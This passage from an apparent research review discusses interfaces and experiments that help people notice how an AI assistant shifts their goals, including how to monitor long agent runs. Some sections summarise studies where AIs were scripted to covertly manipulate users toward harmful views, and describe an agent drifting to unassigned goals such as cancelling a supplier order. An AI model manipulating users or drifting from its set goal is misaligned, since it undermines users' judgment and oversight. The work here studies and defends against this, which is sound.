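Participants may also have understood "execution" differently in the two ratings. The questionnaire gave deciding where to go as an example of execution, while CoTrace uses the word for producing the output, almost all of which came from the chatbot. One participant, who had used the chatbot's plan as a starting point and chosen among its options, objected that CoTrace had missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Someone could lower their rating because they had adopted CoTrace's definition, without learning anything new about the conversation.

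Participants seem to have done more than copy the scores. Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but realised that "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The same person rejected CoTrace's claim that the chatbot had influenced their wish for a "wow factor" by offering summit and rooftop views. In the Roop study, the editing history helped participants remember what had happened, but some who accepted that they had taken the recorded actions still disputed how much those actions should count.

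The study shows that an analysis like this can change how people see their contribution, but not whether they became better at judging it or just deferred to the display. If people who saw deliberately wrong scores changed their ratings just as much, deference would be the more likely explanation.

### When the source is unclear

Even a perfect transcript can't always show whether the assistant caused a change, because the analyst might have thought of replacing supplier B without it. Suppose that, in an experiment, 60 out of 100 analysts consider replacing a supplier without prompting, and 90 out of 100 do so after an assistant suggests it. If the suggestion discourages nobody from considering it, about 30 of those 90 considered it because of the assistant, and the other 60 would have done so anyway. An interface could truthfully tell all 90 that the assistant suggested it first, but "you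 considered this because of the assistant" would be false for two-thirds of them. An analyst could learn more about her own case by writing down her next step before reading the assistant's reply.

Some ideas depend on both the person and the assistant. Suppose the assistant asks what would settle whether supplier B is at fault, and the engineer replies by offering to trace the mislabelled parts. Only the engineer knew that tracing was possible, but might not have mentioned it without the question. Under CoTrace's scoring, the engineer would get 5 points for introducing the idea. The engineer's share of the credit would be 62.5% if the question scored 3, and 83% if it scored 1. If the question scored 3 and the assistant had also made two related remarks that scored 2 each, the assistant would get 58% of the credit for an idea the engineer proposed. The sentence "The engineer proposed this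 in reply to the assistant's question" is more informative than any of these figures.

An assistant may also repeat what the person has already said. Suppose the analyst had complained in her first message about supplier B's late deliveries. The suggestion at turn 3 would then partly repeat her complaint, although the assistant would have turned it into a decision. CoTrace might link the two messages if it rated them as similar enough, but not if she had complained in a different conversation that was missing from the log. An interface should show her original words beside the suggestion. Otherwise she might mistake the assistant's version for a second opinion and count her own view twice.

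### Why a percentage can't show whether influence was good

The assistant's suggestion at turn 3 drew the analyst away from a question she still needed to answer. At turn 10, the assistant pointed out a risk she had missed, that a new supplier's first batches might also have defects. A simple count or percentage treats these as equal contributions from the AI. It doesn't show what each influence led to, which determines whether it was useful or misleading, or how far the reasons supported it, which determines whether it was excessive.

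A low percentage doesn't guarantee that the assistant had little influence, because one suggestion that replaces the main goal can matter more than twenty about formatting. A high percentage may be what a person wants if they are new to a subject and the assistant's requirements are sound.

The share of requirements traced to the assistant also depends on which model is the judge, and a display that gives a single figure hides that choice. When Kim and colleagues compared judges, GPT-5.2 traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% to it and divided the conversations into about 2.7 times as many requirements. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's judgments matched GPT-5.2's more closely.

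Measuring the AI's contribution as a percentage is more of a problem when people have a reason to lower that percentage. Hoque and colleagues report that Author's Guild guidance limited AI-generated text to 5% of a work but didn't explain how to measure it. The average HaLLMark story would fall within that limit and the average story from the plain editor would exceed it, although writers asked the AI for new content about equally often with both tools. One writer worried that readers would reduce their work to a single number.

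People who see the same detailed analysis can still disagree about what it means. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used AI on an assignment. CoTrace led them to revise three of their four ratings of how much the students had relied on AI, but they did not change any grades. One grader gave the first student 0 because the AI had completed the assignment, while the other gave the same student 100.

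## Choosing when to show changes and how much effort to ask

By turn 3, the factory record contains enough to show the analyst that the assistant proposed a new goal and that she accepted it. The designer still has to decide when to show her this. She may stop reading notices if they appear too often, but if this one appears too late, she may already have spent the afternoon on a decision she didn't need to make.

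| Choice | Option | In the factory case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the work | The analyst writes down what she wants to find out |
| | During the work | A notice at turn 3 points out the new goal |
| | After the work | A summary lists the changes before she sends her report |
| Visibility | Always visible | Her first goal stays on screen beside the current one |
| | On request | She opens a history when she wants it |
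| | Triggered | A notice appears only when a goal has been replaced |
| Effort | Invitation | She can ignore the notice and carry on |
| | Forced pause | She can't continue until she confirms the goal |

A designer can combine these options, for example by keeping the first goal on screen all the time and adding a notice for large changes. A prompt before the work begins can't show a change, but it records a starting point in the analyst's own words. A summary afterwards doesn't interrupt the work, but by then the analyst may be reluctant to abandon a finished report. Most of the experimental evidence concerns prompts before the work begins.

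### Asking for goals before the AI writes

In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 297 US adults each wrote two briefs with an AI chat beside an editable document. One brief was about whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other was about how a company should introduce hybrid work. For the first brief, 153 people had extra panels and 144 did not. After the person's first request, one panel had prompts for the message, reader, desired outcome, main objective and scope. A second panel then showed approaches, structures and points to consider, generated for that request. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

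The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random brief written with the panels would score higher than a random one written without them about 58% of the time. In the second task, people who had used the panels earlier still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to about 56% on the same comparison.

| | First task, with panels | First task, without panels | Second task, had panels earlier | Second task, never had panels |
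|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled a topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The extra time doesn't seem to explain the better briefs, since people who spent longer did not write better ones once the researchers controlled for use of the panels. What people learned about prompting may explain some of the later advantage. In the second task, those who had used the panels scored 14.4 out of 39 for how clearly their prompts stated goals and divided up the work, compared with 11.1 for the others.

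These gains took more effort. People rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt 0.25 points less in control, although the panels gave them more to control. They also found it harder to keep track of their ideas, by about one point out of ten. Kewenig and colleagues call this productive friction, meaning added effort that improves the result even though people like the tool less.

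The evidence for the improvement has several weaknesses. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before they saw the data. The main judge of quality was an AI model, GPT-5.4, whose scores agreed only moderately with people's (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human raters scored 117 of the briefs. On the 107 not used to calibrate the model, the raters' scores showed a larger advantage than the model's (0.44 points compared with 0.07 in the first task). But the researchers had removed headings and other formatting from only the model's copies, so layout may explain part of that difference.

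The recall results are even less certain. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, about half of those invited, and they got credit for naming either topic, even if they mixed up the order. For the first task, the panels multiplied the odds of recall by an estimated 5.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21.3. The second task came right after the first, so the study can't show whether better prompting lasts for weeks.

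The experiment also tested prompts to specify goals, not a display of how those goals changed. Both groups could see the AI's edits highlighted and look back through versions of the document, so seeing changes to the text cannot explain the difference between the groups. A panel like this would have recorded "find out why defects rose" at the start of the factory conversation, but the analyst would still have needed something to remind her of that goal at turn 3.

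People who used the panels reported breaking their task into smaller steps but not setting clearer goals, even though their later prompts contained clearer goals than the other group's. They seem to have changed how they expressed goals without noticing, which suggests why a record might help.

Some participants disliked having to specify everything at the start in limited time. Others wanted to refine their earlier choices or lock sentences they were happy with. Kewenig and colleagues did not analyse these comments systematically, but they conclude that designers should spread the questions across the draft. At the start, the interface could ask the analyst only what she wants to find out. Once she has some evidence to discuss, it could ask what evidence would convince the plant manager.

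### Stepping in while people work

A tool can ask questions only when the person's message suggests they are needed. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks students' questions to a chatbot before they send them. It checks whether each question specifies both the knowledge the student needs and the kind of help they want, such as a hint or a worked example. If either is missing, the tool asks the student to revise the question and suggests options based on their code and the conversation so far. It stops asking once students write specific questions unprompted.

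Forty college students learned to ask specific questions and then completed three web-programming tasks with a chatbot. Half of them also had HelpCoach, a tool that made suggestions after they drafted a question. The HelpCoach group wrote a significantly larger share of specific questions, even in first drafts written before the tool made any suggestions. They also remembered more a week later, by 1.10 standard deviations, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

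Both groups had the training, so the reminders during the task added something that instruction beforehand had not. In an earlier classroom study of 44 students, Jin and colleagues tried two simpler kinds of help that appeared on every other message, whether or not the student needed it. Students said it was hard to balance reflecting on their questions with solving the problem, which is a reason to interrupt only when the message calls for it.

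An interface could apply the same idea when the analyst writes "go ahead", by showing this before she sends it, "This starts a decision about supplier B. Do you want to leave the cause of the defects open?" If she had instead written "Leave the cause for now and work out whether to drop B", she would already have shown that she knew about the change, so the interface could skip the question.

Fading needs more care here than in HelpCoach. A student who learns to ask specific questions may no longer need the reminders, but the analyst can become very good at stating goals and still miss the next gradual change. Small prompts could fade as she gets used to the interface, but her first goal should stay on screen.

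Triggers also make mistakes. In the classroom study, the model Jin and colleagues used to label questions was 83% accurate on whether a question specified the knowledge needed, and 83% accurate on whether it specified the kind of help. If those errors were independent, both labels would be right for only about 69% of questions. A trigger with this error rate would sometimes interrupt people who had asked a good question and miss others who needed help.

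A designer can avoid triggers by attaching a short comment to everything the AI suggests. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 people who used AI to make shortlists, a task similar to choosing job applicants to interview. The AI proposed factors for ranking the options. For some participants, each factor came with a "provocation", a comment of at most two sentences that warned of the factor's risks, biases or limits, or mentioned an alternative. The provocations were always visible, and nobody had to respond to them.

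Drosos and colleagues found that provocations could prompt people to think critically about the task and their own thinking. They mainly studied how people experienced the provocations, so the study is better evidence that such thinking can happen than of how often it does. Five things affected that experience: how urgent the task was, how important it was, how much expertise the person had, whether they could act on the provocation, and how responsible they felt for the result.

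Those conditions could change during one afternoon at the factory. The analyst might welcome a warning about the inspection log while exploring, but resent it ten minutes before a meeting. A notice that shows both goals and lets her reopen the first would be easier to act on than the message "Your goal may have changed" alone. If she is going to sign the report, a check just before she sends it would come when she is most clearly responsible for it.

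### Showing people how they have used the AI

The closest evidence on showing people how much the AI contributed to their work comes from a study of arithmetic practice. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. During the ten practice problems, some had an AI assistant that gave a complete answer only if they explicitly asked for it. After each problem, some of these people saw a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. They also saw a chart that placed the work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell them how much help to ask for next.

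People who had the assistant but no feedback asked for the complete answer on 18% of the problems the researchers counted, and averaged 62% on the test. Those who also had feedback asked for it on 13% of the problems and averaged 67%. People who practised without AI scored 65%, so feedback brought AI users back to about that level but not clearly above it.

Some participants instead earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and others had both the feedback and the reduced points. Across all the groups with AI, feedback cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51). The researchers had preregistered both predictions and tested only for effects in the predicted direction, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Testing in both directions would have roughly doubled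 those values, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) reach or include 1, the value for no effect. The results are promising, but a second experiment could easily find smaller effects.

Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to request complete answers on consecutive problems. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38%) as without it (39%). But after asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The reduced points led people to use the assistant less overall, but the researchers found no significant effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores.

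This pattern is encouraging for a display that shows the analyst how she has been working. After she replies "go ahead" several times, it could show the message, "You have accepted the assistant's last four suggestions without giving a reason." The message would be accurate whether or not the suggestions were good, and she could decide whether it mattered. The best time to show it might be when she finishes a draft or opens a new file, since the feedback in the experiment also came at a natural break.

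People who saw the feedback changed what they did, but they were not noticeably better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A display might likewise lead the analyst to accept fewer suggestions without making her better at recognising which ones had misled her.

### Invitations and forced pauses

*Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) reviewed 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years to find what they lacked as aids to reflection. Twelve of them involved people deciding or writing with AI. When AI systems slowed people down, they usually imposed the pause instead of letting people choose it. Only one of the twelve supported reflection over time, for example by letting people look back at earlier entries. A display of how goals and judgments have changed would help provide this support.

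Akhtar argues that people should control the pace. Among all the systems reviewed, those that let them do so had 13.5 times the odds of a higher score on the review's other measures of reflective design, after adjusting for the type of system and its physical form. But these scores rate design features, such as whether a system leaves room for interpretation, not whether users reflected more or made better decisions. The twelve AI systems were hand-picked as examples of decision-making and writing tools, so they aren't evidence of how common imposed pauses are in AI products.

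Imposing a pause is sometimes justified, because people who don't realise that their goal has changed have no reason to choose one. Features that make people think before they accept an AI's output are called cognitive forcing functions. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment that compared several of them on AI-generated plans. The one that most reduced over-reliance was not the one people found most helpful, so letting people choose the version they like best could leave them less protected from over-reliance.

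A sensible compromise is to use invitations for most changes and save forced pauses for steps that are hard to undo. The analyst could dismiss a notice that she has moved from the cause to supplier B, but the interface could require her to confirm the goal before it sends B a cancellation. Akhtar describes systems that let people control the pace by setting a rhythm in advance or switching between a quick mode and a more considered one. The analyst might choose to review changes every half hour, or turn on the considered mode when she starts writing her recommendation.

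Akhtar also warns that software can take away a chance to reflect when it notices things for people. A message that explains exactly how the goal changed could have this effect. The interface could first ask the analyst, "What are you trying to find out now?", then put her answer beside her original goal. She could spot the difference herself, and if she didn't, the comparison would still be on the screen.

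### Deciding whether a change can wait

It is worth interrupting someone if doing so is likely to save more work than the interruption costs. If *p* is the chance that the analyst would reverse a change once she saw it, the interface should show it immediately when

$$p \times (\text{work lost if she sees it later} - \text{work lost if she sees it now}) > \text{cost of interrupting her}$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would go back to the cause of the defects if she saw the notice at turn 3. If she would have gone back but didn't see the notice until she had finished the supplier analysis, she would waste 40 minutes. Showing it at turn 3 would therefore save 12 minutes on average, which justifies a half-minute interruption. Now suppose the assistant has switched from percentages to defects per thousand parts. If there is a 5% chance that she would switch back, and seeing the notice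 late would mean two minutes of corrections, an immediate notice would save only six seconds on average, so that change can wait for a summary.

These numbers are guesses, and a designer would rarely know them well. The comparison is still useful because it separates the size of a change from its urgency. A large change can wait if nothing will depend on it before the next break, while a small one may need attention at once if the analyst is about to send the result to someone else. The calculation doesn't account for how each unnecessary notice makes her less likely to read the next one. A designer should therefore interrupt her only when the benefit is much greater than the disruption of a single interruption.

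### Long agent runs

An AI agent can take many steps without a reply from the person who set the task. Suppose the analyst asks one to find out why defects rose, gives it access to the inspection logs, the purchasing system and her email, and leaves it for three hours. Its goals and evidence could change dozens of times before she looks again. A notice on her screen won't help if she isn't there, so the designer has to decide which changes should stop the agent.

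| Change during the run | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to cancel an order with supplier B | Stop and ask | The analyst may be unable to undo it |
| It stops looking for the cause and starts choosing a new supplier | Stop and ask | The rest of the run would serve a goal she didn't set |
| It finds that the inspection log has the wrong supplier labels | Set aside work that relies on the log and continue with the rest | Other checks, such as the machine settings, don't depend on it |
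| It finds a second log that agrees with the first | Report it in the summary | It strengthens a conclusion without changing the plan |
| It checks the machines before the suppliers instead of after | Keep it in the full record | The order doesn't affect the answer |

The third row requires a record of what each result depends on, like the one used in truth maintenance. Without it, the software would have to either stop the whole run or let the agent keep relying on a bad log.

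A language model used to select which changes should stop a long run would probably stop it too often. Suppose a three-hour run contains 200 changes, five of which should stop it. A model that catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 10% of the others would stop the run 24 times on average, or about once every seven or eight minutes. Fewer than one in five of those stops would be justified. The analyst would soon start to approve changes without reading them, or give up on leaving the agent alone.

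Software can recognise some events without a model's judgment. If an agent can send email only through a particular tool, the software can hold every call to that tool until the analyst approves it. A change of goal doesn't produce a specific tool call that the software can detect. The designer could have the agent state its goal before each new stage, and stop the agent if that goal no longer matches the one the analyst set. A model would still have to compare the two goals, but only a few times per run. The agent's statement could be wrong, so the software should check it against what the agent has been doing.

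Kewenig and colleagues cite a study of agent interfaces that gives some guidance on how large those stages should be. It compared splitting AI-assisted work into large phases for assumptions, planning and code with splitting it into many smaller steps. Both approaches helped people steer the AI and check its work. Larger phases require fewer stops, which is some reason to try them first.

More frequent messages can also give the agent more influence over the analyst's goal. In the CoTrace simulations, an assistant that had to send a message before each action contributed more of the requirements than one that could work silently. If the agent proposes a next step every time it stops, the analyst may accept a series of small changes to her goal while believing she is supervising the agent. At each stop, the interface should display her original goal before the agent's proposal.

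When she returns, the summary could begin with her original goal and the agent's current one, then list any evidence the agent withdrew and any conclusion that depended on it. A chronological list of 200 changes would be little better than a chat log. Comparing only the start and the end would miss a goal that changed and then changed back, so the summary should separately list anything the agent did outside the original goal, such as writing to a supplier.

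Prompts before the work starts matter more with agents, because one instruction can set off hours of activity. Kewenig and colleagues expect human involvement to shrink to a few important moments, when people specify the task and check the result. They did not test their panels on long, multi-step tasks, and recommend that future studies do so. The findings on phases and over-reliance also do not establish whether people notice that an agent's goal has changed, which is a separate question from whether they can steer the agent or check its plan.

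### Will people ignore or resent these displays?

Many people will probably ignore a display they have to open. In the second writing task, 119 of the 297 participants used a prompt that copied at least half of the task reminder or the full task description, even though the best briefs could win a £20 bonus. The share was 37% among people who had used the panels earlier and 44% among the others. Someone who copies the task instead of putting it in their own words seems unlikely to open a history of how their goals have changed. This is another reason to keep the first goal in view instead of relying on the history.

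The evidence on resentment is more mixed. The writing panels increased workload and made people rate the AI less favourably. But feedback on how people used AI did not appear to make practising fractions feel harder. People who received it rated their mental effort at 7.24 out of 9, compared with 7.55 for those who had the assistant alone and 7.84 for those who lost points for asking for help. Only the difference between the feedback and reduced-points groups was significant. OnGoal's users reported less mental demand than people with the plain chat.

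These tools required different amounts of work. People using the writing panels had to make a series of choices before they got a draft, while the feedback gave them a few lines to read and OnGoal did some of their checking for them. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't prove that this was the reason, but it suggests that a display can inform people without making the work feel much harder, as long as they don't have to respond to every change.

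A display may help people even if they give it low ratings. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less, and in which experienced software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People often misjudge whether a tool is helping them, so designers need to measure people's work as well as ask for their opinions.

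It is also a mistake to treat complaints as proof that friction is productive, because extra effort can simply waste time. Participants who asked for a way to lock sentences had found a real gap in the tool, and fixing it would not have removed any useful thinking. A designer could test each step that requires extra effort by removing it for some users. If their work is just as good and they are just as likely to notice a changed goal, the step wasn't worth the effort.

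The interface can also use people's reactions to notices to decide when to show them, if it records those reactions clearly. When the analyst closes a notice, she may have read it and decided to carry on, or she may just want it off her screen. Two buttons, "Yes, this is my goal now" and "Not now", would help distinguish these cases and take no more effort than one. If she often chooses the first, she probably knows that her goals are changing, and the interface could show her fewer notices. If she keeps choosing the second, it should hold the notice until her next break.

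## Testing whether a display helps people notice AI influence

A designer can count how often the analyst opens the history or presses "Yes, this is my goal now", but these counts don't show whether she can tell a suggestion that helped her from one that misled her. Dasgupta and colleagues hope that a display of changes would help people tell the difference. To test that, researchers need to know which of the AI's suggestions are good, and the simplest way is to plant both good and bad suggestions themselves.

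### An experiment with planted suggestions

Suppose participants play the factory analyst. They receive invented inspection logs, delivery records and machine settings, and have an hour to advise the plant manager with an AI's help. The AI chats normally, except that a hidden script makes it offer 20 suggestions.

| Suggestion | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 12 | "Compare February's figures with March's" | Keep |
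| Misleading | 4 | "Supplier B's failure rate doubled in March", when the log shows no change | Undo |
| New goal that fits the brief | 2 | "Check whether bad parts reached customers" | Keep |
| New goal that conflicts with the brief | 2 | "Decide whether to replace supplier B" | Undo |

A new goal normally can't be judged correct or incorrect, so the manager's brief has to include a basis for judging it. According to the brief, she wants to know about any danger to customers and won't discuss replacing a supplier until she knows the cause of the defects.

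To test for excessive influence, researchers could have the assistant cite a document for half of the helpful suggestions and give no reason for the other half. They would record participants' estimates before and after each suggestion. If the estimates changed as much without a reason as with one, participants would be deferring to the assistant, even though its suggestions were right.

People must be able to catch the planted errors. If almost nobody does, the groups will look alike whatever display they have. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues first tried two kinds of error on 21 people in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Six noticed when a plan broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline, but only one noticed when a plan contradicted its source.

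Errors shouldn't be too common either, because an assistant that is often wrong would put every group on guard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people saw an AI make errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and were willing to pay less for it when it made more errors. Here, six of the 20 suggestions (30%) are bad.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with the help of suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Researchers should therefore recruit working analysts as well as novices, since a display might help one group and not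 the other.

If a language model writes the suggestions during the conversation, some will not contain the influence they were meant to plant. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) scripted manipulative turns for GPT-4o and had two people check a sample. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 turns that should have contained it. A test of a display should include the same check, made by someone who doesn't know which group each conversation came from.

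### What each comparison isolates

Researchers would randomly assign participants to a plain chat, a chat with a static summary, or a chat with a display of changes. The summary would show the current goal, sources and conclusion. The display would also show earlier versions and who proposed each change.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Summary against plain chat | Whether it helps to be reminded where the work stands |
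| Display against summary | Whether it helps to see how the work got there, and who changed it |
| Display against plain chat | The total benefit, but not its cause |

The second comparison is the real test of the claim. The summary and the display should appear at the same moments and take about as long to read. Otherwise, people who see the display might do better only because they stopped to think more often.

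Two recent experiments resemble this one, though both used displays that warn people about manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI for advice on topics such as managing money, while the AI secretly steered them towards a harmful view. About half used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics in the AI's replies, explains them and summarises them across the conversation. People who used it moved 3.3 points towards the harmful view on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

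This is good evidence that an interface can reduce influence during a conversation. But DISARM took its labels from the AI's secret plan, which an ordinary tool could not access. When Smith and colleagues had a separate model label replies from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human annotators. Displaying changes is an easier task because it only requires identifying who proposed a goal, not judging whether the proposal was manipulative.

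Every participant in that study also talked to a manipulative AI, so a display that simply made people reject whatever an AI said would have produced the same result.

The AI Watchdog study had a similar gap. An animated dog barked when software detected manipulation, and people could dismiss its warning. These warnings cut the share of steered recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to each warning, the share was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues scored compliance only with the steered recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether people also rejected good ones. The 14 good suggestions in the factory experiment would show this.

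### Asking for the decision first

At the end, participants say which changes they would keep. To answer, they need a list of the changes, which is itself a display. Seeing the list could help the plain chat group so much that the display being tested appears to make no difference.

People seem to recognise manipulation more easily when they have a neutral reply to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants who saw both kinds of reply recognised the manipulation in 82.9% of cases. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people could flag any message during a live conversation, and 80% flagged none of the ten manipulative turns. The tasks differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to matter when choosing the order of questions in a test of a display.

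Participants should therefore submit their advice to the manager first, then write down from memory what changed during the work and who started each change. They should see the list only after that, and mark each item "keep" or "undo". If the display group gives better advice but all three groups do equally well with the list, showing a single list before people submit their work might be enough, and designers could skip the live display.

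The list should include a few changes that never happened, because people can remember things they did not see. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the control group reported seeing a label that said they were talking to an AI, although nobody had shown them one.

The advice and the list measure different things, and people can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI tailored a stock recommendation to each person's context. People noticed this and acknowledged that it influenced them, but noticing seemed to do little to make them resist. With the AI Watchdog warnings, by contrast, people followed fewer steered recommendations but did not flag more turns or report more awareness of manipulation. A display could therefore improve the advice without helping people see what the AI had done, so better advice alone would not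 support the claim about noticing influence.

### Debriefing people who were misled

Some participants will finish the hour believing something false because the researchers arranged it. The factory is invented, so a false belief about supplier B can't affect anyone's real work. But people may still feel foolish, or leave with a worse opinion of AI than the evidence supports.

Telling participants in the debriefing only that the assistant was biased is unlikely to be enough. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments on writing assistants, people who learned of the bias afterwards kept their new opinions. The debriefing should go through each misleading suggestion, show the document that contradicts it, and let the person revise their advice. Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error in this way. They also assured people that their answer would not affect their pay before asking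 whether they had noticed the error.

Smith and colleagues debriefed people in two stages. They first revealed the AI's hidden aim and asked people to rate its advice again, so that they could measure what this disclosure changed. They then explained the purpose of the study. People's general trust in AI assistants still fell in both groups. In the factory debriefing, researchers should therefore also point out which suggestions were helpful, and explain that they planted the bad ones and that most people miss some of them.

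It could also show people how much the assistant influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way. The paper suggests showing people afterwards how the source they said they preferred compares with the one that influenced them more. In the factory experiment, everyone, including people who had used the plain chat, could see the full history of changes at this point.

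### Scoring people's judgments with d′

Each answer on the list is a judgment about whether to undo a change. A hit is a decision to undo a bad change, and a false alarm is a decision to undo a good one. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. Someone who undoes good and bad changes equally often has a d′ of 0. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good changes from bad ones.

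Suppose researchers test two displays:

| | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.52 − (−0.84) = 1.37 | 1.04 − (−0.13) = 1.16 |
| Correct answers out of 20, on average | 15.4 | 12.8 |

People using Display 2 catch more of the bad changes but also undo nearly half of the good ones, so their d′ is lower. If researchers planted only bad changes, Display 2 would still rank first.

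With six bad changes per person, some people will undo all six, and the z-score of a 100% hit rate is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, so six out of six becomes 6.5/7, or 93%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

A second measure, the criterion *c*, shows how readily people undo changes of either kind:

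$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

It is 0.16 for Display 1 and −0.46 for Display 2. The lower number means that people need less evidence before they reject something.

An interface can change people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need to say yes, without changing their discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone, but neither discrimination (d′) nor accuracy differed significantly. People who explored the evidence with an AI that made no recommendation had about the same criterion as people working alone.

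The main experiment by Zheng and colleagues seems to have produced a similar shift. They gave 180 people three plans each for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and planted a broken requirement in two of the three. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. This half spent less time reviewing the plans (55 seconds on average, compared with 81 for the others) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

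The published rates for single paragraphs allow an estimate of d′, which measures how well people tell faulty paragraphs from sound ones. People who had answered questions requested changes to 34% of the faulty paragraphs and 12% of the sound ones, for a d′ of 0.76. The others requested changes to 43% and 19%, for a d′ of 0.70. The questions seem to have made people accept more paragraphs of both kinds without making them worse at telling the two apart. These estimates are rough because they use group averages and because some people requested changes to a sound paragraph to suit their taste.

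Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan when the error was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Being asked about a topic may have made them feel that the assistant had dealt with it. A display that asks the analyst to confirm her goal, with a prompt such as "Is this now the goal?", could have the same effect, so researchers should test whether people check the work less carefully after they answer.

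### How many people the experiment needs

A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To compare two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. (This *d* is unrelated to d′.) The writing panels tested by Kewenig and colleagues improved people's briefs by 0.29 standard deviations. If a display of changes improved people's d′ scores by as much, the experiment would need about 187 people per group, or 561 in total.

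Turned around, the formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect:

| Study | People per group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| OnGoal | 10 | 1.25 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 30 | 0.72 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 90 | 0.42 |
| Smith and colleagues | 238 and 250 | 0.25 |

With 20 participants, OnGoal could have detected only a very large benefit. Each of Criticality's 13 participants used both tools, but detecting an effect of 0.29 with that design would still take about 94 people if scores with the two tools correlated at 0.5. The factory experiment can't easily use that design, because anyone who finds a planted error in the first session will look for others in the second.

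The effect could be larger or smaller than 0.29. DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs by 0.50 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that large would take only 63 people per group. But its warnings were blunter than a history of changes, and its control group had no summary. The difference between a display and a good summary could easily be smaller than 0.29, and halving the effect would quadruple the number of people needed. Researchers should also name the display-against-summary comparison as the main test in advance. If they gave all three comparisons equal status and corrected for the extra chances of a false positive, they would need about 249 people per group to detect an effect of 0.29.

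### Measuring agreement between the person and the AI

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest four other things to measure: how similarly the person and the AI frame the purpose, how often they use the same sources, how often their inferences conflict, and how differently they assess consequences. Dasgupta and colleagues give no formulas, but each measure is easy to quantify.

| Measure | One way to calculate it | Factory example |
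|---|---|---|
| Agreement on purpose | Goals both list ÷ all different goals listed | 2 of 5, or 0.4 |
| Overlap of sources | Sources both use ÷ all different sources used | 6 of 12, or 0.5 |
| Rate of conflicting inferences | Conflicting answers ÷ questions both answered | 3 of 15, or 0.2 |
| Difference in assessed consequences | Average gap between their ratings | 50% and 80% for one risk, a gap of 30 points |

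In the second row, the analyst used 8 sources and the assistant used 10. They shared 6, so there were 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 different sources, and the overlap is 6/12.

A high score on these measures can be a bad sign. Before the warehouse reported that the labels were wrong, the analyst and the assistant both relied on the inspection log and blamed supplier B. Their sources and inferences matched because they shared the same error. Agreement can also come from deference. When the analyst typed "go ahead" at turn 3, she abandoned her own question and began pursuing the same goal as the assistant, so the measure of purpose would have improved.

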